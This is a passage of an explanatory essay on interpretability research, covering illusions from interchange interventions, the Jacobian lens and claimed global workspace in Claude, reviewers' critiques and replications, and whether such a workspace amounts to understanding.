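Only C carries the input to the output. A is disconnected from the output, and B is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never changes. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, so that A, B and C hold 1, 0 and 1. The researcher then swaps in the state from a run on 5, but only along a direction that combines A and B equally. Only A contributes to the difference between the runs along that direction, but the swap changes A and B equally. The units now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. The swap reproduces the other run's output for every pair of inputs, so the researcher might conclude that A and B carry the input to the output.

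The test on the adding network could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the network computed *b* + *c* first but also held an unused copy of *a* + *b*. A swap along a direction that joined the copy to a dormant unit could produce 9, the output the wrong explanation predicts.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, once in an MLP block and once in the residual stream. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name and how often it changed the answer.

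| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping everything in the MLP block slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping a single direction within it greatly weakened that answer. Removing the part of the direction that later layers cannot read eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine representation of the names' order.

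Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to unit C, which really does carry the input. Part of C's direction also counts as disconnected, because a change to B can cancel out a change to C. Without that part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The check would therefore reject the correct explanation. Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They consider this a failure to find any structure, and therefore not an illusion.

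The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself, but it is less convincing about GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in their three-unit network, because rotating the axes makes the directions exchange roles. They argued that such a rotation in a real model would have to mix separate components. They also defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. The comparison with the whole MLP activation supports them, because it suggests that the swap created an effect the MLP does not normally have.

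*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to directions that the model does use. In its thought experiment, an ordinary English language model gains one unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing reads this unit, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A linear mapping can still combine the unit with the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swapping in a state from a sentence about a woman could then turn "the man next to the counter is" into "the man next to the counter are", as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs. The paper reports that distributed alignment search found such combinations, which it calls parasite features, in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

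This is a serious problem for explanations that rest on a direction chosen because swapping it changed the output. The evidence from Othello-GPT is less vulnerable because Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, and used the model's moves as a separate test. A direction found by such a probe might still include a part that affects moves by accident, but that would be unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves across many boards.

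### Words for internal states

When a researcher finds a direction that is active in sentences about France and names it "France", the name is the researcher's interpretation. The direction might instead respond to French words, to countries in western Europe, or to whichever country the text mentioned last. *Parasite Features* distinguishes between what determines a feature's value (its input side) and how the feature affects the output (its output side), and the name has to fit both.

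To check whether an internal state represents France, a researcher could replace it with the state for Germany and ask the model for the country's capital. The answer should change from Paris to Berlin. Questions about currency or continent would be useless because the answers are the same for both countries. To find out whether the state only indicates that the text is in French, the researcher could use a French sentence about Belgium.

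Labels can also group a network's states incorrectly, as "black" and "white" did for Othello-GPT, where "mine" and "yours" were the better labels. The term "board state" would not have revealed the mistake, because it fits both pairs.

Naming an internal state with a familiar word can also suggest more understanding than the researchers found. Someone who reads "France" thinks of a place with a government, a coastline and a history, but the network might use the state only to retrieve a capital and a language. Following Drew McDermott's advice about neutral names, a researcher could give the state a number, list the inputs that activate it and the outputs it changes, and then ask whether the list justifies calling it a representation of France.

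### Tests that an explanation could fail

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on a random network. Random baselines have since become a research topic themselves, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders beat them. A random control can expose a test that any network would pass, as it did for the flexible mappings of Pythia. It may not expose a parasite feature, because the direction that changes the verb exists only in a network that has learned grammar.

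A restricted mapping is less able to do the task itself. Researchers can start with the simplest mapping and report how much the score improves as they allow more complicated ones. They can also test the mapping on material unlike its training data, such as new names. *Parasite Features* argues that restricting the mapping is not enough, since its examples use linear mappings. It concludes that high accuracy under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

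Researchers should also fix their predictions before they run the test. In the adding example, anyone can write down 9 and 6 in advance, but with a language model it is easy to find a reason for a changed answer afterwards. The best predictions are about outputs that researchers didn't use in their search. If they find a direction for the temperature of Mia's ice by using sentences that end in "melted", they could predict that changing it will also alter the model's answer about whether there is a puddle. The supposed rule about women and plural verbs can be checked without any intervention. If the model followed it, it would write "the woman are", and it doesn't.

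Finally, an explanation needs to be tested against alternatives. The result of a swap from 4, 5, 6 fits both *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* as the adding network's first step, but a researcher who had considered only *a* + *b* could take it as confirmation. For their network, Méloux and colleagues could list all 56 formulas for XOR up to a chosen depth. They know of no systematic way to choose candidate algorithms for larger networks, so researchers who study a language model can test only the explanations that somebody has thought of.

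## Global broadcast and the lens used to look for it

Othello-GPT uses its record of the board for a single purpose, but the argument from internal evidence requires one representation with many uses. Global workspace theory, from research on the brain, describes how a system might share information this way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations with many of the properties the theory describes. They found these representations with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, so the strength of their evidence depends on how the lens works.

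### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how brain circuits might implement it. Dehaene and Naccache summarise it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of three reviews invited by Anthropic. On their account, the brain contains many specialised systems, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and without awareness. The workspace selects one piece of information and makes it available to all of them.

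Suppose a woman walking on a frozen lake hears the ice crack. Her hearing identifies the sound automatically. If that information reaches the workspace, she can use it to warn a friend, stand still or remember where the water is shallow. The workspace also sends information to the systems that produce speech, so researchers usually treat a person's ability to report something as the main sign that it reached the workspace.

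Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote another of the reviews. Butlin and colleagues list four conditions for a global workspace:

1. The system has specialised modules that do sophisticated work in parallel.
2. A workspace with limited capacity connects the modules, so information has to be selected for entry.
3. All the modules receive whatever is in the workspace.
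4. The present contents of the workspace influence what enters next, which allows the system to carry out a task in steps.

The theory also predicts an effect called ignition. A stimulus too weak to reach awareness causes a small, brief wave of activity in specialised circuits. If the stimulus is strong enough, activity surges after about a quarter of a second, spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other areas, and sustains itself. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes the full surge and sometimes doesn't, with few responses in between.

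Loops of connections sustain this activity in the brain. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers, so Claude can't have a workspace built in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues thought Claude might still have developed something that does the same job, because a shared format would let one part of the network write a result once and many other parts read it.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

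Researchers can find out what is in a person's workspace by asking them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for an internal equivalent in the model: activations that dispose it to say a particular word if the occasion arises.

Let *h* be the residual stream at one position in a middle layer, and let *z* be the residual stream in the final layer, at the same position or a later one. If a researcher changes *h* very slightly, *z* changes by approximately

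Δ*z* ≈ (∂*z*/∂*h*) Δ*h*

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers that shows how each entry in *h* affects each entry in *z*. The model's last step multiplies *z* by the unembedding matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If we leave out a rescaling step, the change therefore shifts the tokens' scores by *W*(∂*z*/∂*h*)Δ*h*.

A Jacobian computed on one text depends on what the model is doing with that text. To remove this dependence, Gurnee and colleagues took an average:

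*J* = average of ∂*z*(*q*)/∂*h*(*p*) over all positions *p*, all positions *q* ≥ *p*, and 1,000 texts

Each text was 128 tokens long and resembled the model's training data. The result is one matrix *J* for each layer. To read an activation, they skip the remaining layers and use *J* in their place:

reading = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and "softmax" is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The top words on the list are those the activation most disposes the model to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. Each token's J-lens vector is its row of the matrix *WJ*.

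The averaging separates what the model could output from what it is about to output. The table below uses invented numbers to show what might happen if a researcher slightly strengthened a direction that represents ice.

| Text so far | Change in score for "ice" | Change in score for "melted" |
|---|---|---|
| Mia left the ice in the sun, and it | 1 | 3 |
| What did Mia leave in the sun? She left some | 4 | 0 |
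| To cool her drink, Mia added some | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 |

In the first text, the model uses the information about ice to predict "melted", so a lens based only on that text would mislabel the direction. Over many texts, such particular uses tend to average out, while the model's disposition to say "ice" remains.

The lens also includes effects on later positions. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the third review, explains why this matters with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models retrieve facts about Jordan, including basketball, as soon as they reach his surname. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well come up later. According to Nanda, versions of the lens limited to the current position do only slightly better in tests than the logit lens, an older method.

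### Differences from older lenses

The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer activation directly by *W*. This amounts to setting *J* to the identity matrix, as if the remaining layers left the activation unchanged. The lens works well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same concept in a different direction.

The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It tends to skip ahead to the answer. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Claude had to work out that a question was about Mars and then answer "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in later layers but gave meaningless fragments before that. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards.

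Nanda explains that a trained map uses anything in the activation that helps predict the final layer, including clues to concepts the model has not yet worked out. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off much further processing, so it mostly reflects concepts already present in the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either older lens. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, which is reasonable for a tool meant to find the concepts a model uses to reach its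 output.

### The J-space and the swap

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could combine to form any activation. The J-space contains only the activations that combine a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts.

A two-dimensional example shows why the limit matters. Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Positive combinations of two of them cover the whole plane, but if only one is allowed, the J-space is only three rays from the origin. The activation (2, 0.1) is not on any of these rays. Its J-space component is the nearest point on one of them, (2, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0.1).

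The lens can also be used to replace one concept with another. Suppose the J-lens vector for "France" is *v*ₛ = (1, 0, 0), the one for "China" is *v*ₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is *h* = (3.3, 0.4, 2). The researcher first finds how much of each vector the activation contains:

(3.3, 0.4, 2) = 3*v*ₛ + 0.5*v*ₜ + (0, 0, 2)

The coordinates are 3 for France and 0.5 for China. Exchanging them gives

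0.5*v*ₛ + 3*v*ₜ + (0, 0, 2) = (2.3, 2.4, 2)

The last entry is still 2 because its direction is at right angles to both vectors, so the swap doesn't change it. The dot products of *h* with the two vectors are 3.3 and 2.3, which differ from the coordinates. The dot product for China is high mainly because the two vectors point in similar directions, so using dot products as the amounts would greatly overstate how much of the China vector the activation contains. When Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of swap in Claude, its answers to several questions about France often became the right answers for China.

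### A band of middle layers

Most of the structural results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with depth given as a percentage of the way through the network. In roughly the first third, the lens gives mostly meaningless words. Between about 38% and 92%, it gives words that often appear in neither the prompt nor the next few words of output. In the last few layers, it gives the next token. For example, when the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the top word in several middle layers was "orange", but in the final layers it was the rest of the word Claude was copying.

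Gurnee and colleagues located the boundaries by measuring how similar the J-lens vectors for different tokens were to one another in each layer, then comparing these patterns across layers. The layers fell into three blocks, and other measures changed at similar depths. For instance, the top word in the list was more likely to stay the same from one position to the next in the middle block, as expected if the model keeps representing a topic while the individual words change.

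All of these measures use the J-lens, so the boundary at 38% might only mark where the lens starts to work. Early layers could contain reportable concepts in a form that an average over so many later layers misses.

### Ambiguous inputs

Another experiment tested the boundary without using the lens. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's starting vector with a blend of the vectors for two countries, A and B. They then measured how far the resulting activation *h* lay along the line from the activation for pure B to the one for pure A:

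share of A = (*h* − *h*_B) · (*h*_A − *h*_B) / |*h*_A − *h*_B|²

The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation roughly followed the blend, so an input that was 40% France and 60% Spain gave an activation about 40% of the way from Spain to France. From about 38% depth onwards, the activation was usually close to one country or the other, and it switched abruptly as the blend passed a threshold. Even when the blend was most ambiguous, individual sentences tended to produce activations closer to one country than the other.

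This is good evidence that something changes in the model at the depth where the lens's output becomes readable, but it is weaker evidence for ignition. In the brain, ignition determines whether a stimulus becomes widely available at all, whereas in this experiment some country was always present and the model had only to settle on which one. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and others that found similarly sharp boundaries in middle layers, so abrupt settling may be a common property of these networks.

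Dehaene and Naccache suggested a closer test: show a model an image at gradually increasing contrast and see whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. They first drafted their review before the experiment with blended countries. In a later addition, they accept that the experiment shows a quick transition to an all-or-none representation, but they still list ignition among the things not yet fully demonstrated.

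### How much the J-space holds

To estimate the capacity of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25 vectors. Those vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions could explain. Most of what the model represents, including much low-level information about grammar and text layout, therefore lies outside the J-space.

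Several of the 25 directions can belong to one idea. After Claude read only the word "shark", the top 25 included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers gave it lists of 80 words and checked at each comma how many of those words were among the top 25 readings in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present, and usually one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet reached. When a list changed from animals to colours, most of the animals dropped out after a single colour.

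These results suggest that the J-space holds a topic and the words that go with it rather than a stored list. Dehaene and Naccache had thought 25 concepts were too many for a human-like workspace, since most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. The list experiment partly addresses this objection. Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens cannot count concepts it has no word for, so the J-space's real capacity could be larger than estimated.

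Even if the capacity is small, it may restrict Claude less than it would restrict a person. Attention heads can retrieve a fact from earlier in the text, so the model does not have to keep it in the J-space to use it later.

### Amplification and relay

A broadcast can reach the rest of the network through later layers at the same position or through attention heads at later positions. Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the network processes J-lens vectors differently from other vectors along each route.

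To test the route through the layers, the researchers fed vectors of equal length into the next MLP block and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, the output for J-lens vectors was about ten times as large as for random vectors. Vectors along the directions in which individual MLP neurons write their outputs produced no such increase. The measurement is approximate because the researchers fed in each vector alone, and an MLP block may respond differently when other information is present.

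For the route through attention, the researchers tested whether an attention head produces a large output for J-lens vectors and whether it keeps them recognisable. For example, if a head receives the vector for "ice", its output should be closer to that vector than to the vectors for other tokens. They selected the 1% of middle-layer heads that did best on both tests and called them broadcast heads.

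The main control used the same J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which kept their lengths and the angles between them but changed their directions. The best heads for the rotated vectors scored much lower. Removing the broadcast heads also disturbed the J-space more than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In the worst-affected middle layers, 67% of the top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when random heads were removed. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so the broadcast heads affect the J-space much more than they affect ordinary prediction.

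Butlin and colleagues consider this promising but inconclusive. The published scores are averages over many vectors, so the heads might relay only parts of the J-space or relay it imperfectly.

### Whether it is a workspace

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Some representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use (a privileged set).
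2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the system (a privileged stream).
3. The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, with modules that all receive its contents (a full workspace).

They think the evidence for the privileged set is strong. They see encouraging signs for the stream but are not completely convinced. The representations might have become accessible by separate routes that have little influence on one another, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The following table compares the evidence with the four conditions for a full workspace.

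| Condition | Evidence in Claude | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules | Much routine processing works without the J-space | Evidence of separate, self-contained modules |
| Limited capacity | About 25 active directions and few unrelated words | A way to count concepts that the lens cannot name |
| Broadcast to all modules | Amplification, broadcast heads and use of one concept for many questions | A clear meaning for "all modules" in a network without them |
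| Selection by present contents | Later steps of a calculation follow from earlier ones | A known mechanism for entry |

Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the theory, are more enthusiastic. They list five similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. In both, the contents are reportable, there is room for only a few of them, they connect widely with the rest of the network, many processes can use the same one, and they support deliberate reasoning while routine processing goes on elsewhere. They also note that a few words stand out sharply in the J-space while most are near zero, as they would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols.

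Besides the doubts about ignition and capacity, they give two main differences between the human workspace and Claude's. First, global workspace theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, but the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. They consider this important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether machines can have a workspace. Second, the human workspace sustains its own activity, while Claude processes information only in response to input. They suggest that the sequence of layers and Claude's ability to read its own earlier output may partly make up for this. They also mention that Claude has no body and that a conversation leaves no lasting change in its weights.

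Erik Hoel, a critic of current theories of consciousness, thinks Anthropic has kept the name and dropped most of the requirements. In The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks why anyone should prefer the new definition to the older ones, which language models clearly fail to meet. An earlier preprint, *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), supports some caution about the architecture. It turned the theory into six markers and found at most partial evidence of them in language models alone, with more in complete systems that use tools. It appeared six months before the J-lens results, so it could not take them into account.

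"Workspace" is a fair name for a limited set of representations that many processes can use. The name is misleading if it suggests that researchers have found the modules, or the competition between them, that gave the theory its original purpose. The weaker sense may be enough for the argument about understanding, since modules are not part of that argument.

### Whether the lens finds only what it selects

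Hoel's more serious objection is that the method is circular. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, and he calls the result "smeared reportability", a disposition to report averaged over many texts. He thinks the other workspace properties naturally come with reportability. On his reading, broadcast means only that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information, and ignition means only that the model settles on an interpretation at some point.

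Butlin and colleagues have a similar worry about the structural results. A lens that selects directions for their effect on the output should also find directions with large effects inside the network, which could explain some of the tenfold amplification. Gurnee and colleagues also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which they had found without the J-lens. The next MLP block most strongly amplified the features that were most aligned with the J-space, but they still used the lens to identify those features.

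The rotated vectors are also an incomplete answer. They rule out that any set of vectors with the same lengths and angles would work equally well, but they were not selected for their effect on the output. A stronger control would use directions that affect the final layer just as much without corresponding to particular words. The broadcast heads are somewhat harder to explain away, because a head could pass on a direction's influence without keeping the direction recognisable as the same word.

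Several other results did not have to follow from the way the lens works:

- The change at 38% depth also appeared in the experiment with blended countries, where the main measurement did not use the lens.
- When the researchers built representations of intermediate concepts without the lens, most of their effect on reasoning came from the small part inside the J-space.
- Swapping the language of a passage in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the language but not the language in which it continued the passage. If the lens simply found directions with strong control over all output, the continuation should have changed too.

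Hoel also suggests a plainer description, in which internal processing gradually turns into output and the lens picks up more of that output in later layers. This fits the end of the network well but the middle less well, because some words reach the top of the lens's ranking and are then replaced. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top-ranked number was initially 21, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Both 21 and 42 are steps in the calculation rather than early versions of the answer.

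Nanda offers a different reason not to be too surprised. A model that works in several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream is the only connection between layers. If many circuits produce or use the concept of basketball, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Models often use a concept to output the word for it, so training may pull that direction towards the one that produces the word. Nanda already suspected that such a space existed before he read the paper. His argument suggests that the J-space is less remarkable, and perhaps common to most capable language models, but it also makes the finding more believable.

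The objection is strongest when people use the J-space as evidence of conscious experience. The Intrinsic Perspective calls the problem "strict dependency", which arises when a theory's predictions about consciousness come from the same source as the reports used to check them. If the lens predicts that Claude is conscious of oranges because Claude is disposed to say "orange", then hearing it say "orange" is hardly an independent test. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Their claim that it has a shared set of representations could have failed, for example if the swaps had changed routine predictions as much as answers that required reasoning.

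### Replications and missing concepts

Hoel expects that the paper will never be peer reviewed. The invited reviews partly substitute for peer review, and Dehaene and Naccache's questions led to new experiments, but Anthropic chose the reviewers. Outside researchers cannot repeat the work on Claude because its weights are not public. Anthropic has released code for applying the lens to other models, and Hugging Face's explainer reproduces a small example on an open model.

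Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, attempted a fuller replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They computed the lens from only 25 texts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the details were mixed:

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item a model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
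| Blocks of layers | Similar but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Questions in other languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. The factual questions may have been too easy, since the model might relate France and Paris so simply that it did not need two separate steps. His team did not report testing the amplification by MLP blocks or the broadcast heads, so the evidence for broadcast through the weights still comes only from Anthropic. Nanda also says he is not convinced of every detail in the paper's account of the J-space's structure.

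Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for short Chinese phrases. The replication also found that when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, such as a line that might be from a poem, the lens often detected a phrase that means "what does it mean". Pushing the activations away from these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. Nanda calls this preliminary, but it suggests that models may use concepts that English tokens cannot express.

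The lens has one vector per token, so it can find "black" but not "blackmail", which Claude's tokeniser splits. Gurnee and colleagues accept that this is a major limitation and tried to fix it with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, and found the direction that best distinguishes them from passages for other words. The template lens recovered "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

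Butlin and colleagues therefore distinguish the J-space from a possible "W-space", the set of representations that would serve as the model's workspace. The J-space may have separate entries for "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" where the W-space has one concept, and the J-space may have no entry for "sheepdog". The J-space's boundaries are also uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues chose the end of the middle band after looking at the data, without a principled definition of where the workspace stops and preparation for output begins. They don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and at some positions they could not make sense of the words the lens produced.

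The lens also treats the J-space as an unordered collection of words. If Claude read that a dog had bitten a man, the lens might give "dog", "man" and "bite", but those words would also fit a man biting a dog. Claude may well represent who bit whom, but a list of words does not show how.

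## Whether a workspace amounts to understanding

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the J-space in Claude, the model still wrote fluent text but did badly at reasoning it had to do silently. This result seems to separate fluent imitation from understanding within a single system. But programs from the 1970s also shared results among many processes, and few people would say those programs understood anything.

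### Fluency and reasoning in one model

A comparison between a person and a chatbot, or between two chatbots, mixes many differences together. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers and kept the weights and the prompts the same. The altered model judged grammar and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero. The strongest argument from this result runs as follows:

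1. The altered model shows how fluent a system can be without the J-space.
2. The intact model can also work out an unstated fact and use it to answer a question.
3. The two have the same training, weights and prompts, so none of these explains the difference.
4. The intact model therefore has some internal organisation that flexible reasoning needs and fluency does not.

If understanding means having an internal model and using it flexibly, this organisation is at least part of understanding. The experiment also lets researchers study an actual fluent imitator instead of guessing how one would perform.

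One objection is that damage often affects difficult tasks first. A drunk person may chat normally and fail at mental arithmetic, but this does not show that chatting and arithmetic depend on separate systems. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage elsewhere has the opposite effect. Jack Merullo and colleagues may have found that opposite effect when they impaired a model's recall but mostly spared its logical reasoning. They used a different model and method, so the two results together are only suggestive.

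The tasks also don't divide neatly into fluency and reasoning. Without the J-space, Claude did much worse at trivia questions than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though a model that only repeats its training text should be best at recalling single facts. It also got much worse at summarising and translating. Its performance held up on choosing among given answers, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar, where the answer is in the text or comes from a short list. Most of the tasks it got worse at require it to come up with its own words.

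J-lens directions dispose the model to say particular words, so removing them may have partly just made words harder to produce. Gurnee and colleagues tried to prevent this by sparing the ten words the intact model was most likely to output. That should protect the next word, but perhaps not one the model needs later in its answer. The swaps are harder to explain this way. When the researchers replaced "ant" with "spider" during a question about legs, the answer changed from 6 to 8, and losing a word would not explain why the model gave the right number for a different animal.

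### What the reviewers concluded about parrots

Two of the reviews that Anthropic invited apply the results to the parrot debate. Dehaene and Naccache start from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that when words behave like things in the world, they refer to those things and there is thinking behind them. They consider this too behaviourist, because people easily attribute depth to words. They say the debate "can now be resolved" by looking inside, with tools such as the J-lens for language models and recordings of neurons for brains. They were already impressed by Karvonen's chess model, and they see the J-space as a similar discovery.

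Butlin and colleagues write that the findings "point strongly away" from the idea that language models only regurgitate learned associations. Neither they nor Anthropic had expected such results, and they think this should make people less confident about the limits of what next-token prediction can produce.

Both reviews take the parrot claim to mean that models lack conceptual depth, and they have a good case against it. A model that only repeated associations between words would not need an unspoken intermediate step that changes its answer when researchers change it. Neither review uses the J-space to argue that a model's words refer to things in the world, which the 2021 paper also denied. The claim that models do "nothing more" than repeat associations is also easy to refute, because one counterexample is enough. A subtler critic could accept that the shared store exists and say that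 it contains only associations.

### Shared results in older programs

The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a five-year programme on speech understanding in the 1970s. One result was Hearsay-II, which Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* as a general framework for coordinating independent processes. Its predecessor, Hearsay-I, came from Carnegie Mellon University in 1971–72 and had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. Erman and Lesser, in their tutorial *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, call Hearsay-I a successful attempt at "machine understanding of speech" in specialised domains. Drew McDermott warned about this kind of label in 1976.

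Hearsay-II had a shared store called a blackboard. Separate, specialized processes could read hypotheses about the speech from it, add new ones and revise existing ones. Suppose such a program received the spoken sentence "Mia left the ice in the sun". One process might post both "ice" and "eyes" as possible words. Another, which used data on how often words occur together, might raise the rating of "ice", and a process that assembled phrases could then use that result.

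In one respect, the program fits global workspace theory better than Claude does, because it had clearly separate modules. But it could recover the right words without storing anything about what ice is or does. Later programmers built workspaces deliberately, but their programs had similar limits. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) mention CMattie, a 1999 program that scheduled university seminars by reading and sending messages in ordinary language. They consider such systems less significant, partly because the systems were very simple and could not have done much more without major design changes.

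These programs mainly lacked content. A workspace distributes whatever it receives, so if the entry for "ice" contains only a sound and a part of speech, that is all any process receives. Claude's entries are connected to much more, as the swap of France for China showed.

Rich content is still not enough to show understanding, because a spreadsheet of countries would behave in much the same way. If someone changed the name in a lookup formula from France to China, they would get China's capital, language and continent. Nanda compares factual recall in language models, as in his Michael Jordan example, to a database lookup with the name as the key. A model could therefore put a key in a shared space and use it to look up memorised facts. The swaps succeeded in only about 40% of trials, and even the successes do not rule out this kind of lookup, because the capital of China appears many times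 in any large collection of text.

An experiment that followed a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache illustrates the same point more clearly. In people, linking two events across a gap of a second or two seems to require conscious access. For an equivalent test of Claude, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at supplying the last word after longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Carrying even an arbitrary association across a gap therefore depended on the J-space, so a task's dependence on the J-space is weak evidence that the model grasps anything beyond an association.

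Engineers also wrote the processes in Hearsay-II, while Claude acquired its concepts in training. This difference probably matters more as evidence of understanding than as a requirement for it. Block held that his list-searching machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, and by the same reasoning a hand-written copy of Claude would understand as much as Claude does. The difference is still evidence because programmers can build a concept to suit a particular task, and nobody did that for Claude's concept of France.

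The most important requirement for understanding, beyond a workspace, is the ability to use information correctly in new cases. A model that represents the temperature around Mia's ice should be able to predict what happens if she leaves it beside a heater in Antarctica, even if no text has described that situation. A workspace would help by bringing together the facts about heaters and Antarctica, but it can't supply those facts or the knowledge of how they interact. On this view, a workspace is useful mainly to a system that already has an internal model.

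Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main argument supports this indirectly. They argue that if global workspace theory is correct, existing language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and give it features such as memory and goals, come close to meeting the theory's conditions for phenomenal consciousness, and simple design changes would let them meet those conditions fully. Their conclusion is about experience, but the simplicity of the changes matters for understanding too. If an agent did not already know how ice behaves, adding a workspace would not teach it, but would only let it use its existing knowledge in more ways.

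Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a workspace does more than make information available. It also processes that information into one consistent picture where possible, which they say is why people who look at a drawing of an impossible object see it flip between versions. A system that built such a picture of a situation and made it available for many purposes would meet most of the requirements of the flexible-use account. The J-lens produces an unordered list of words, which is not yet enough to show whether Claude does this.

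### Understanding without broadcast

Claude can also do a lot without the J-space. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Claude still continued Spanish passages in Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Given this and the multiple-choice results, either such tasks don't require understanding or understanding is possible without broadcast.

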